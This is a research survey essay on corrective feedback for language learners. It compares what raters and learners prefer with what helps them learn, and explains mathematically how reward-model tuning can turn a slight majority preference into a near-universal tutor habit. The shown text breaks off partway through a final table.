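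The evidence that raters reward praise is even weaker. Blender's reply praised the student ("Excitement is a good one!"), but it also repeated the student's idea and asked for more, so raters might have liked any of these things.

Raters who generally prefer agreeable replies would tend to favour recasts over explicit corrections, because a recast can sound like agreement, while an explicit correction has to tell the learner that she was wrong. This would be true even of raters with no opinion about how people learn languages. None of these studies measured whether raters favour recasts in this way.

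A confident tone matters most when the rater can't check the explanation. A learner who doesn't know the grammar might well believe that "built" is a present tense verb. Teachers are more likely to notice the mistake. Those in the 2026 study agreed fairly well about whether comments were factually correct (0.65 out of 1), but the study did not compare confident and hesitant versions of the same comment.

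Tack and Piech removed seven of their 120 raters for consistently choosing the reply in the same position, and the organisers of the 2023 competition removed five of their 298. Both studies also randomised the order of the replies, so position is unlikely to explain their results.

Raters can disagree for reasons other than bias or carelessness. In the 2026 study, the teachers' agreement about overall quality was only 0.45. When the researchers asked them to review some of their conflicting ratings, the teachers stood by their judgments and gave reasons. A developer who averages such ratings into a single score may hide a real disagreement about how to teach.

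A fairly simple experiment could separate raters' preference for a type of correction from their preference for polish. Raters would see "You need the past tense" and "You should say 'went'" as replies to the same learner, each in a tidy version and a version full of typos. Researchers could measure how much raters care about typos and how much about being given the answer. They could repeat the experiment with praise or extra length in place of typos, and use both teachers and learners as raters.

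## Do raters favour minimal corrections or fluent rewrites?

When raters compare corrections of a written sentence, polish is part of the correction itself. Software for grammatical error correction takes a sentence and returns a corrected version, usually without an explanation, and its developers have to decide how much it should change. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), give this example:

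| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | From this scope, social media has shorten our distance. |
| Minimal correction | From this scope, social media has shortened our distance. |
| Fluent rewrite | From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us. |

The minimal correction fixes only the verb. The rewrite sounds more natural, and some of its extra changes are arguably corrections too, since "scope" is the wrong word. Human raters have mostly preferred rewrites like this one, while three AI judges in a 2026 study were almost evenly split. But these raters were judging sentences rather than learning from them, and in experiments learners have revised their own texts more accurately after plain error correction.

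### From counting edits to ranking sentences

Older measures of correction software compare its edits with those in a reference, a correction written by a person. Precision (*P*) is the share of the software's edits that match the reference, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's edits that the software made. The usual score combines them:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

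This gives precision more weight than recall, because developers consider a wrong correction worse than a missed error. Suppose the reference only changes "shorten" to "shortened". The minimal correction then scores 1. If the software counts the fluent rewrite as three edits, only one matches, so *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.38.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested whether people would agree with such scores. Experts and crowdworkers wrote minimal corrections and fluent rewrites of sentences from essays by university students in Singapore. Other crowdworkers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they kept the meaning. On the resulting scale, the experts' rewrites scored 1.16, their minimal corrections 0.27 and the uncorrected sentences −2.93. The raters preferred rewrites even when asked about grammar, although the researchers had not defined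 what counted as grammatical. But fixing the errors raised the score by about 3.2 points, while rewriting for fluency added only about 0.9 more.

The raters also tolerated a lot of rewriting. Crowdworkers made about seven changes per sentence in their rewrites and experts made four, but the two sets effectively tied in the raters' judgments.

In *JFLEG*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) gave developers four fluent human corrections to aim for on each of 1,511 learner sentences. They also found that rewriting for fluency can change the learner's meaning. The best of the four automatic systems they tested did so in 15 sentences out of 100. For example, it turned "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly" into "First, please let me buy something bad." A rater who didn't check the original might see little wrong with that rewrite.

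Later systems did much better. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024), three native English speakers ranked corrections by people and by software. Fluent human rewrites came first, GPT-3.5 second and experts' minimal corrections about fifth. The top two places were the same whether the raters judged whole sentences or individual edits.

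For individual sentences, however, the rankings depended heavily on what raters were asked to judge. In one case, two corrections tied for first when a rater judged the edits, but came first and fifth when the same rater judged the finished sentences. The average agreement between raters' edit judgements and their own sentence judgements was only 0.36 out of 1. A developer who shows raters only the finished sentences may therefore collect quite different preference labels from one who shows them the edits.

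### What did the AI judges prefer?

Scores based on matching edits can penalise any good correction, minimal or fluent, that differs from the reference. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, compared the human rankings from 2024 with those of ERRANT, a standard tool that counts matching edits. ERRANT ranked the fluent human rewrites, which the raters liked best, last of 14, and the experts' minimal corrections 13th.

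Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, SURE, to score corrections without a reference. They took learner sentences with at least two errors and collected human corrections and software output for each. They also asked GPT-4o to correct each sentence and, separately, to rewrite it naturally.

Three AI judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) then chose the better correction in each of 8,093 pairs. The researchers told them not to declare ties and not to use the amount of editing as a criterion. All three agreed on 4,846 pairs (59.9%). The researchers trained SURE on a random sample of 2,400 of these, so its training labels record the preferences of AI judges rather than those of learners or teachers.

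| Comparison | Judges preferred the rewrite | Judges preferred the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or minimal correction | 601 | 560 |
| Rewrite or fluency edit | 518 | 28 |

The other 693 pairs compared two corrections of the same style. Rewrites won 52% of their comparisons with minimal corrections, a margin that could easily be chance, and 95% of their comparisons with fluency edits, which also aim at natural English. Many of the fluency edits were probably the human corrections from JFLEG. Napoles and colleagues had found awkward wording in 23% of a sample of those corrections and grammatical errors in 10%, so the judges may have been rejecting flawed English more than rewarding bold rewriting.

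GPT-4o's rewrites won 69.6% of all their comparisons and its "minimal" versions won 53.8%, but this gap doesn't clearly show that raters prefer rewriting. The figures cover all opponents, and the rewrites may have won more often partly because they faced weaker ones. GPT-4o was also never told to keep its changes small in the "minimal" version. If it polished those sentences too, some comparisons between the two styles were really between two rewrites.

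The judges' overall choice had little to do with which correction better preserved the learner's meaning. They rated the correction they preferred as more fluent in 91% of the 2,400 pairs, but as more faithful to the original in only 53%.

On pairs from the 2024 rankings, each of the three AI judges made the same choice as the human raters between 75.5% and 80.5% of the time. When all three judges agreed, their choice matched the raters' 83.1% of the time. Ryu and colleagues also asked four people to judge 50 of the pairs on which the AI judges all agreed. At least three of the four people made the same choice on 31 pairs, and that choice matched the AI judges' on 24 of them.

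Ryu and colleagues also checked whether the AI judges favoured rewrites too much. When people agreed on whether a rewrite or another kind of correction was better, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the AI judges. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges did not favour rewrites excessively. However, the percentages imply that the check used only about 12 pairs, which is far too few to rule out such a bias.

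AI judges may come to match human raters more closely. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) found that larger models agreed better with human rankings. For a language tutor this would be both an advantage and a drawback, because a judge that predicted native speakers' choices perfectly would also reproduce their preference for rewrites.

Including rewrites in the training data raised SURE's agreement with human edit judgements from 77.2% to 79.2% on pairs that compared a rewriting system with a conventional one, but lowered it from 61.0% to 58.8% on pairs from two conventional systems. A reward model for a tutor that makes only small corrections would need to be good at telling such corrections apart. Training on a reward model can also make a system consistently do what only a slight majority of raters prefer.

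### Correcting more than the errors

General AI models tend to overcorrect, which means they change grammatical text to make it more fluent. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that they swap synonyms and polish style even when told only to correct grammatical errors, and suggests that this is partly because such instructions state a goal without saying which edits are allowed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) links the tendency to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, so raters' preferences may not be the original cause.

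Overcorrection may be a bigger problem for learners who make few errors. *Grammatical Error Feedback* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2024) compared GPT-4o with GECToR, an older tool that predicts individual edits, on 300 essays from English exams. GPT-4o scored higher on the original essays, with an *F*₀.₅ of 43.6 out of 100 against GECToR's 40.9. It scored lower, at 23.1 against 26.1, on versions with three quarters of the errors already corrected. Bannò and colleagues think overcorrection is the most likely reason. But *F*₀.₅ rewards only edits that match the reference corrections, so some of the changes it penalised may have been improvements.

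Developers can reduce overcorrection. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) have a model correct the same sentence several times, then keep only the edits that recur often enough. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, describes an experiment with 1,000 short essays by Korean learners. Careful instructions did not stop GPT-4o from overcorrecting, but further training on about 500 examples of minimal correction largely did.

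### What do learners do with a rewritten text?

The post also explains why a teacher might prefer minimal corrections. In its example, changing "I enjoy to watch movies" to "I enjoy watching movies" shows the learner which form follows "enjoy". Rewriting the sentence as "I'm a big film fan" produces good English but removes the error without correcting it. Even a rewrite that includes "enjoy watching" may hide the correction among stylistic changes. This argument rests on Schmidt's idea about noticing and on a teacher's experience in South Korea. The experiment with GPT-4o tested the model's corrections, not whether anyone learned from them.

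Researchers in second language acquisition have tested fluent rewrites of learners' own texts, called reformulations. In two experiments reported in *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback*, Sachs and Polio (2007) had learners write a text, compare it with a corrected or reformulated version, and then revise it. The first experiment had 15 adult learners of English and the second had 54 participants. In both, learners revised significantly more accurately after error correction than after reformulation.

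The layout of the feedback may explain part of this. Error corrections stand out on the page, while a reformulation is a clean text that the learner has to compare with her own. Software could mark every change in a reformulation, but the marks would not show which changes fixed errors.

Santos, López-Serrano and Manchón (2010), in *The Differential Effect of Two Types of Direct Written Corrective Feedback*, gave learners more help with the comparison. Eight Spanish pupils aged 15 or 16 wrote a story in pairs. Two days later, they had up to 50 minutes to list each change in a table and identify the type of error. After another two days, each pupil rewrote the story without the feedback. The feedback was a reformulation in the first week and error correction, on a different story, in the second.

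On average, the pupils correctly used 83% of the error corrections but only 64% of the reformulations. They had listed every change in both weeks, so it is less likely that they overlooked changes in the reformulations. They may have had too much to remember, since the teacher made 52 changes in the reformulations and 29 in the corrections. All the pupils also received the reformulation first, so practice could have helped them with the corrections. When Santos and colleagues counted the faulty clauses that each pupil had at least partly fixed, the difference was no longer significant.

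The rewrites also have an advantage that the percentages don't show. Across all eight pupils, the revised stories contained 67 changes from the reformulations and 46 from the corrections. Most of the difference was in vocabulary, where the reformulations led to 35 changes and the corrections to 15. The corrections led to more changes in grammatical form, 26 against 13. The stories and their errors were different, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but it suggests that a rewrite can offer a learner more new wording while helping less with her grammar.

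In interviews, the pupils said they preferred error correction because it was easier to spot and use. Native speakers chose the opposite when they ranked finished sentences. All eight pupils also thought reformulation could greatly improve their English, but they said it was new to them and would take getting used to.

Both studies measured revision, which is a poor guide to learning gain, so reformulation may be better or worse for learning than these results suggest. Focused feedback has a larger average effect, which gives some reason to expect that changing a lot at once makes learning harder, but the studies of focused feedback compared amounts of correction and did not test rewriting.

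### When the learner wants a natural text

A learner who is about to send a job application may want a letter that reads well rather than a lesson, and a fluent rewrite serves her better. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that language learners ultimately care about fluency, although they accept that labelled errors can help students correct specific mistakes.

Minimal correction also does little for a sentence that is grammatical but odd, such as their example "Firstly, someone having any kind of disease belongs to his or her privacy." A tool that corrects only grammatical errors would leave this sentence alone, and the learner might conclude that it was fine. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), which draws on 3,830 short texts by 120 Japanese pupils, treats accuracy and naturalness as separate problems. It describes AI as a "copilot" that can help non-native writers sound more natural, but warns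 that too much rewriting can lose the learner's original structure.

The experiments don't yet show that advanced learners are the most likely to benefit from fluent models, though this seems plausible because they make fewer basic errors and can more easily tell a correction from a change of style. Even Sachs and Polio's participants, whom Santos and colleagues describe as university students of high-intermediate proficiency, revised more accurately after error correction.

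A tutor could give both a minimal correction and a fluent rewrite. It could mark "shorten" and supply "shortened", then offer the sentence about "the distance between us" as an optional, more natural version and explain why "scope" doesn't work. Raters who saw only the finished sentences couldn't reward the tutor for separating the correction from the optional rewrite.

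## Do learners learn most from the feedback they prefer?

Most research on corrective feedback measures either which feedback people prefer or how much they learn from it. Very few researchers have measured both in the same people, which is necessary to find out whether the two are related. Some have instead asked learners how much they think they learned. This is easier to measure, but learners can be wrong. Studies have found that learners sometimes prefer feedback that also seems to teach them well, but sometimes choose feedback that they think teaches them less.

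### Liking and learning in the same students

*Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (2026) describes an experiment that measured both preference and learning. University students, nearly all of them Czech speakers, chatted in English with a tutor called Alex, which ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. They had 12 short sessions over four weeks. One group saw a correction straight after each message that contained an error, and the other saw the corrections in a list at the end of the session. Alex corrected only the first error in each message and, at random, marked the wrong word, showed the corrected sentence or did both. Of the 66 students who enrolled, 54 finished, 24 with immediate correction and 30 with delayed correction.

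Before and after the four weeks, students rated how effective chatbots are for learning a language and ranked them against other tools, such as books and games. The researchers averaged the two scores. The groups had similar scores at the start, but by the end the students with immediate correction thought more highly of chatbots. The difference was *d* = 0.56, which only just reached statistical significance.

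To measure learning, the researchers gave each student 25 sentences from her own earlier messages, about 15 of them with errors, and asked her to correct them. The immediate group did better here too (*d* = 0.37), but the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that timing influenced students' preferences but had no significant effect on their learning.

That overstates the gap between liking and learning. With groups this small, each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.55, so timing could easily have had the same effect on both. If anything, students also preferred the version they learned slightly more from.

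However, the test was a weak measure of learning. Students corrected old sentences, some of which Alex had already corrected for them, so the task was closer to revision than to new language use. The researchers also counted errors across the 12 sessions and found no significant relationship with timing. Most students (72%) said they had learned some English from Alex, but without a pretest or a control group, there is no way to tell how many were right.

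### A human tutor or an AI?

Researchers at a university in the Asia–Pacific region ran two six-week studies of feedback on writing. In one, 48 learners of English wrote a paragraph every week. Some discussed it with a human tutor for half an hour, and the others received comments by email from GPT-4, a 2023 model. On a writing test marked out of 40, the tutored students improved by 6.9 points and the GPT-4 group by 5.8, not a significant difference. The test required new writing, so it measured learning, but the scores also covered content, coherence and use of sources.

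In the other study, 43 different students received both kinds of feedback every week and said which they would choose if they could have only one. In an average week, about 20 chose GPT-4 and 18 chose the tutor. Those who chose the tutor liked being able to talk and ask questions, while those who chose GPT-4 found its comments clear and specific.

The two kinds of feedback were equally popular and led to roughly equal results. But the two studies used different students, so we can't tell whether those who preferred GPT-4's feedback would have learned more from it. Preferences could have split evenly because each student knew which feedback suited them, or because students were guessing.

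A larger experiment in Hong Kong, with 1,267 university students, found that preferences and results agreed. Essay scores improved most with human feedback, next most with a mixture of human and AI feedback, and least with AI feedback alone. In interviews, students preferred human feedback because they found it more personal and specific and trusted it more. However, the experiment measured revision rather than learning gain, and essay scores reflect more than grammar. *Optimizing EFL Article Accuracy with Hybrid AI-Teacher Feedback* (2026) measures a narrower outcome, the use of English articles by 140 Iranian medical students, so better ideas or organisation can't account for an improvement.

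People's opinions of feedback also depend on who they think wrote it. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which students rated AI feedback highly when they didn't know its source, but were strongly biased against it when they did. It also describes a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found no significant difference in learning between AI and human feedback. A preference for human feedback may therefore depend more on trust than on the feedback itself.

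### Choosing the tutor that seems to teach less

*AI Twin* is the clearest case of learners distinguishing the feedback they like from the feedback they think teaches them. The learner speaks English with an AI partner in short role-plays, such as ordering a coffee. After each turn, the system rephrases her words and speaks the new version in a clone of her voice, and the partner replies to that version. In one example, "I want one hot latte... medium size" becomes "Can I have a medium hot latte?" This is closer to a fluent rewrite than to an ordinary recast, because it changes how she makes the request as well as its grammar.

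Twenty South Korean adults tried this system and two alternatives, in random order, in about an hour. In one alternative, they heard the rephrased version in a neutral American voice. In the other, they read explicit corrections on the screen. After each, they answered questions about their emotional engagement (such as enjoyment and anxiety), cognitive engagement (such as mental effort) and behavioural engagement (such as attention). The average scores out of 6 were:

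| Engagement | Explicit correction | Rephrasing, neutral voice | Rephrasing, own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 4.03 | 4.77 | 4.83 |
| Cognitive | 4.69 | 4.66 | 4.79 |
| Behavioural | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.60 |

Only emotional engagement differed significantly. It was higher with both kinds of rephrasing than with explicit correction, and did not differ significantly between the two. Learners were much more afraid of the system correcting every mistake when it corrected them explicitly. One said that seeing every mistake listed "really hurt my feelings".

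Learners rated the statement "I participated very carefully" 4.15 on average after explicit correction and 3.40 after hearing their own voice. Perhaps explicit correction made them work harder. But this was the only significant result among 12 questions on cognitive and behavioural engagement, so it could also be due to chance.

The researchers then asked which system best supported learning. Nine learners said explicit correction and nine said the cloned voice. Asked which system they would use, ten chose the cloned voice and six chose explicit correction. So at least three learners thought explicit correction taught them best but wouldn't have chosen it. One learner would have picked one system for studying and another for chatting comfortably. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some learners prefer a different system from the one they think teaches them most.

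The researchers did not measure learning gains, so the answers to these two questions don't show which system taught the learners more. The systems also differed in more than whether they rephrased errors or corrected them explicitly. The explicit corrections came as text, with explanations in Korean, and one learner found it hard to focus on the conversation while reading so much. A short spoken correction might have been more popular. Weaker learners also seemed less keen on the cloned voice. Only one of the five at the lowest levels chose it, while both of the most advanced learners did.

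### Do learners mind having to find the answer?

All three systems in that experiment gave learners the correct form. In *ChatBack*, Liang, Davidson and colleagues (2023) compared giving the form with withholding it. They recruited Mandarin speakers through social media to chat in English about travel. The system responded to five common kinds of grammar error. For one group, a pop-up window showed the error and gave the correct form. For another, the window showed the error, gave a hint and asked the learner to try again. If she failed, it gave a fuller hint, and after a second failure it gave the answer. A third group received the same hints from the chatbot instead.

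The analysis covers the 120 learners, out of 175, who made at least one of these errors. Learners who had to correct themselves in the pop-up window felt more confident about their grammar than those who received the answer. Among the learners who had not joined just for fun or out of curiosity, those who corrected themselves also found the feedback more useful. But learners with a wide vocabulary found self-correction more annoying than being told the answer.

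This is some of the best evidence that learners don't always want the answer, but it has several weaknesses. The hints withheld the correct form but also explained the error, so learners may have liked the explanation rather than the chance to correct themselves. An average conversation had fewer than two messages with one of the five errors, so most learners had little chance to get tired of hints. The researchers also compared answers to ten survey questions in several subgroups, so some differences would probably have appeared by chance. They did not test whether anyone's grammar improved.

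Learners also found the hints more frustrating when they came from the chatbot than from the window, although the content and timing were the same. This may be because the chatbot no longer seems like a friendly travel companion once it starts correcting grammar.

### Why would anyone prefer feedback that teaches less?

Learners can feel that they are doing badly even when they are learning well. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory "desirable difficulties". One example is recalling an answer instead of rereading it. In a Harvard experiment published by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in 2019, physics students solved problems in groups in one class and listened to a polished lecture in another. They scored higher on a test after the group problem-solving class, but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

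A prompt may have a similar effect. A learner notices when she struggles to remember "went", but if she hears the word instead, she may feel that she knew it all along. The Harvard experiment was about physics, so it can't show that language learners misjudge corrections in this way. But it is a good reason not to treat the learners' nine-to-nine split in *AI Twin* as evidence of how well the systems taught.

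People who rate a tutor's reply without being the learner face a different problem, because they usually don't see how the learner responds. The value of "Yesterday she …?" depends on that response. A learner who says "went" has practised recalling the word, but if the learner has no idea, the tutor has wasted a turn. Raters have to guess which will happen, whereas "You should say 'went'" gives the correction without needing an answer. Showing raters the learner's next turn would help, though it would only tell them whether the learner repaired the error.

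Teachers and annotators also already know the answer. They might underrate a hint because they don't need it and would rather see "went" straight away. They might also overrate one, because "You need the past tense" seems like enough help to someone who knows the past tense of "go". Liang and colleagues' experiment fits the first possibility, since learners with a wide vocabulary, who probably needed the hints least, found them the most annoying.

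Learners may not choose the level of help that suits them. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback*, Lee, Bralin and colleagues (2026) asked students on a large American physics course to choose between AI feedback written for novices and AI feedback written for advanced students. Both weaker and stronger students mostly preferred the version for novices, although earlier research suggests that detailed explanations can hinder experienced learners. However, Lee and colleagues think the model was bad at writing advanced feedback, in which case the stronger students were right to reject it.

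### Can preference itself help people learn?

Learners' preferences may be a guide to which feedback works, but they could also be part of the reason it works. A learner who trusts a correction may pay more attention to it, and one who enjoys a tutor may keep using it.

Kartchava and Ammar (2014), in *Learners' Beliefs as Mediators of What Is Noticed and Learned*, tested whether learners' beliefs about correction affect what they notice and learn. They gave a questionnaire to 197 French-speaking college students learning English at a high-beginner level. Half of the students then took lessons in which teachers corrected errors in the past tense and in questions about the past. Students who thought correction was important were more likely to notice it, especially when it came as a recast, but the study found no positive relationship between their beliefs and what they learned. This is only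 indirect evidence about preference, because students can believe that correction matters without preferring one kind.

Akiyama (2016), in *Learner Beliefs and Corrective Feedback in Telecollaboration*, followed 12 learners of Japanese in the United States and 12 learners of English in Japan, who met in pairs over Skype for 14 weeks and corrected each other. She analysed 60 errors in Japanese by each of six learners and concluded that all six repaired their errors most often when their partner used the kind of correction they preferred.

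One learner, Alex, fits this very well. He wanted explicit correction, and repaired 15 of the 16 errors that his partner corrected explicitly but only 3 of the 10 that his partner recast. Another learner, Duke, also wanted explicit correction but doesn't fit. He repaired one of two errors after explicit correction and six of ten after a recast. Several of the other comparisons also rest on very few corrections, partly because the learners' partners ignored about half of the errors. The partners may also have chosen explicit correction for errors that were easier to repair. Akiyama also warns that repairing an error is not the same as learning.

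Trust may also matter. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* describes a 2025 study by Soyoof and colleagues in which students who received carefully staged corrections from teachers outperformed students who received feedback from ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to the students' trust in their teachers. If they are right, students' preference for human feedback is more than prejudice, because it affects how much they learn.

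The best argument for taking preference seriously is that learners have to keep practising. Suppose one tutor teaches 25% more per session than another, but learners find it unpleasant and complete 20% fewer sessions. They will learn the same amount in total with either tutor, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If they complete even fewer sessions, they will learn more with the tutor they enjoy. Many learners use AI tutors in their own time and can stop whenever they like, so a trial that requires everyone to finish would overestimate how well an unpopular tutor works in practice.

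There is little direct evidence that disliked corrections drive learners away. *AI Twin* measured engagement within a single hour, and its learners had agreed to stay for all three systems. In the chatbot experiment with Czech-speaking students, three of the four students who gave up partway through the regular sessions were in the group with immediate correction, the version students rated more highly. Four people are far too few to show a pattern, and the sessions were compulsory. A trial that let learners stop when they wanted, and then tested all of them, could measure how corrections affect both whether learners stay and how much they learn.

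Preferences can also change. At the start of Akiyama's project, 7 of the 24 participants wanted recasts most. By the end, 17 did, mainly because recasts didn't interrupt the conversation. But a tutor doesn't have to accept a learner's first reaction. Plonsky and Mills found in 2006 that students believed more strongly in their teacher's feedback after he explained his approach to correcting mistakes. An AI tutor could explain why it is giving a hint and let the learner ask for the answer.

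### Where do preference and learning conflict?

The studies that measure both preference and learning cover only a few kinds of feedback. The table therefore also draws on studies that measure just one of the two, which involved different people and often different replies.

| Feature | What people prefer | What helps learners | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying or withholding the form | Learners are divided, but dislike unclear prompts | Prompts may work better in speech for half-known forms; little difference in writing | Partial conflict |
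| Explicitness | Learners mostly want clear correction; teachers often prefer recasts | Clear signals often help, but estimates vary widely | Agreement with learners, possible conflict with teachers |
| Amount | Learners mostly want many or all errors corrected | Focused written feedback has a larger average effect, though the comparison isn't quite fair | Possible conflict |
| Timing | Learners are divided; chatbot users favoured immediate correction | Immediate correction has a slight advantage | Weak agreement |
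| Tone | Learners and teachers want correction to be friendly | No direct test of learning | No evidence |
| Polish | Raters of finished sentences prefer fluent rewrites | Learners revise more accurately after plain error correction | Conflict over revision, no evidence on learning gain |

At first, the clearest conflict between what learners prefer and what helps them learn seems to involve prompts, which withhold the answer. Explicit correction is both popular and effective, but prompts may work better, and learners may not want them.

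Some of the evidence fits this account. When Akiyama's project began, seven participants most wanted prompts (elicitation, clarification requests or repetition), which withhold the answer. By the end, only one did. The number who most wanted explicit correction fell only from six to five. Experience of real conversations therefore seems to have put these learners off prompts in particular. But their partners gave hardly any prompts, so most of the participants can't have been reacting to prompts they had received.

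Other evidence suggests that the conflict is narrower. Replies such as "You need the past tense" don't give the answer, yet they worked better than recasts in the New Zealand experiment and were popular in Roothooft's survey. Learners object more consistently to prompts that don't tell them what went wrong. Lyster's experiment mixed clear and unclear prompts, so it can't show how well the unclear ones work on their own.

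Students outside language learning can also appreciate feedback that withholds the answer. In a later quiz on the same physics course, Lee and colleagues used a system that pointed out what was missing from each student's written reasoning without giving the solution. About 78% of students called the feedback helpful. Fewer than 10% got the question wrong, compared with more than half in earlier semesters. But the students could see the feedback while they answered, so the lower error rate is better evidence of successful revision than of learning. They also had no version that gave the answer, which they might have preferred.

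Explicit correction may also be less popular than surveys suggest. The learners in *AI Twin* enjoyed it less than rephrasing when they received it turn after turn, and more of them chose the cloned voice. Every version supplied the correct form, so for them the disagreement was about whether to interrupt a conversation with corrections.

In spoken practice, the most important conflict between what learners prefer and what helps them learn is therefore over withholding the answer. It matters only when the learner half knows the form and would still rather be told. Many learners would not need to be told to be satisfied, if the hint is clear. A learner who says "Yesterday she go to work" might well be happy with "You need the past tense" and learn from it. She is more likely to object to "Sorry?", or to any hint when she is in the middle of a story and just wants to finish it.

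## What does a reward model learn from these preferences?

A reward model trained on many choices between explicit corrections and prompts learns how popular each kind of reply is. Tuning a tutor on the model's scores can make it give the more popular kind almost every time, even if that kind won only a modest majority of the choices. The argument for this is mathematical. The closest experiments involve mathematics and general tutoring, and they mostly measure agreement with raters or the satisfaction of simulated students rather than learning.

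### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the same Bradley–Terry model that Tack and Piech used to score tutors' replies, with rewards in place of strengths. For two replies, A and B, to the same learner:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A. The rewards r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two replies, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between the rewards. If r_A is higher than r_B by 1, 73% of raters prefer A.

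During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of raters prefer reply A, "You should say 'went'", to reply B, "You need the past tense". The best fit gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap reflects the share of raters who chose the explicit correction (A). It would be the same if they all had only a slight preference, or if the prompt (B) taught learners more.

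### From scores to a habit

The developer then tunes the tutor to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the best possible result of this tuning is:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/*b*)

Here *y* is a possible reply and r(*y*) is its reward. The tutor gives that reply with probability π₀(*y*) before tuning and π(*y*) afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The larger the number *b*, the less the rewards move the tutor away from its original probabilities.

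If the tutor starts out giving explicit corrections and prompts equally often, tuning with *b* = 0.5 multiplies the odds of an explicit correction by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4, so explicit corrections rise from 50% to 84% of replies. With *b* = 0.1, the tutor gives a prompt only about once in 4,800 replies, even though 30% of raters preferred the prompt.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version of this result and reports that developers typically set *b* between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a tutor would give the more popular of two replies after tuning, if it had been equally likely to give either one beforehand.

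| *b* | 52% of raters prefer it | 70% prefer it | 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The AI judges in Ryu and colleagues' study preferred fluent rewrites to minimal corrections in 52% of comparisons. Even with so slight a preference, a tutor trained at the lowest penalty setting in the table would almost always rewrite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that with no penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward, however small its lead.

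This sharpening can be useful because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, following the majority filters out raters' random mistakes. But it does harm when raters disagree because learners need different things. Slocum and colleagues also propose keeping more variety by separating the penalty for leaving the starting point from a bonus for varied replies. In the example, one setting of their method would keep explicit corrections at 70%. But a tutor that gave prompts at random the other 30% of the time would often give them to the wrong learners.

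The example leaves out several things, including that real tutors rarely start from an even split. When GPT-4o commented on learners' errors in its own words in Coyne and colleagues' study, at most 3% of its comments were hints. If a tutor starts with 3% hints and 70% of raters prefer hints, it will still give the correction in 86% of replies after tuning with *b* = 0.5, but in less than 1% with *b* = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model never gives a particular reply and the tuned model therefore never gives it either, whatever raters think of it.

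A real reward model also scores each reply in the context of its conversation, so it can score prompts higher for some errors and explicit corrections higher for others. It may also learn raters' preferences for length or polish. The formula assumes that tuning finds the best possible policy, which real training may not do.

Developers can also exaggerate the majority before training begins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice. A 70% preference then looks unanimous, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it better as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, so the gap would grow indefinitely without other limits on training.

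### What happens when developers pool the labels?

The 70% in the example could combine groups with very different preferences. Suppose beginners provide 60% of the labels and prefer explicit correction 90% of the time, while advanced learners provide the other 40% and prefer it only 40% of the time. Together they produce the 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4).

If the reward model can't distinguish beginners from advanced learners, it fits one gap of 0.85 for everyone. With *b* = 0.1, the tutor then gives almost every learner the answer, although most advanced learners preferred the prompt. If the reward model's input included each learner's level, it would fit a gap of 2.20 for beginners and −0.41 for advanced learners. A tutor that started out equally likely to give the answer or a prompt would then give advanced learners a prompt 98% of the time.

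Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money.

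Preference labels for a language tutor could fail to show a similar difference in stakes, because each choice counts the same no matter how much it matters to the learner.

With more than two kinds of reply, pooling can favour whichever one fewest people object to. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on pooled choices ranks replies by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Here is a hypothetical example with three groups of learners:

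| Share of learners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Prompt | Recast | Explicit correction |
| 35% | Explicit correction | Recast | Prompt |
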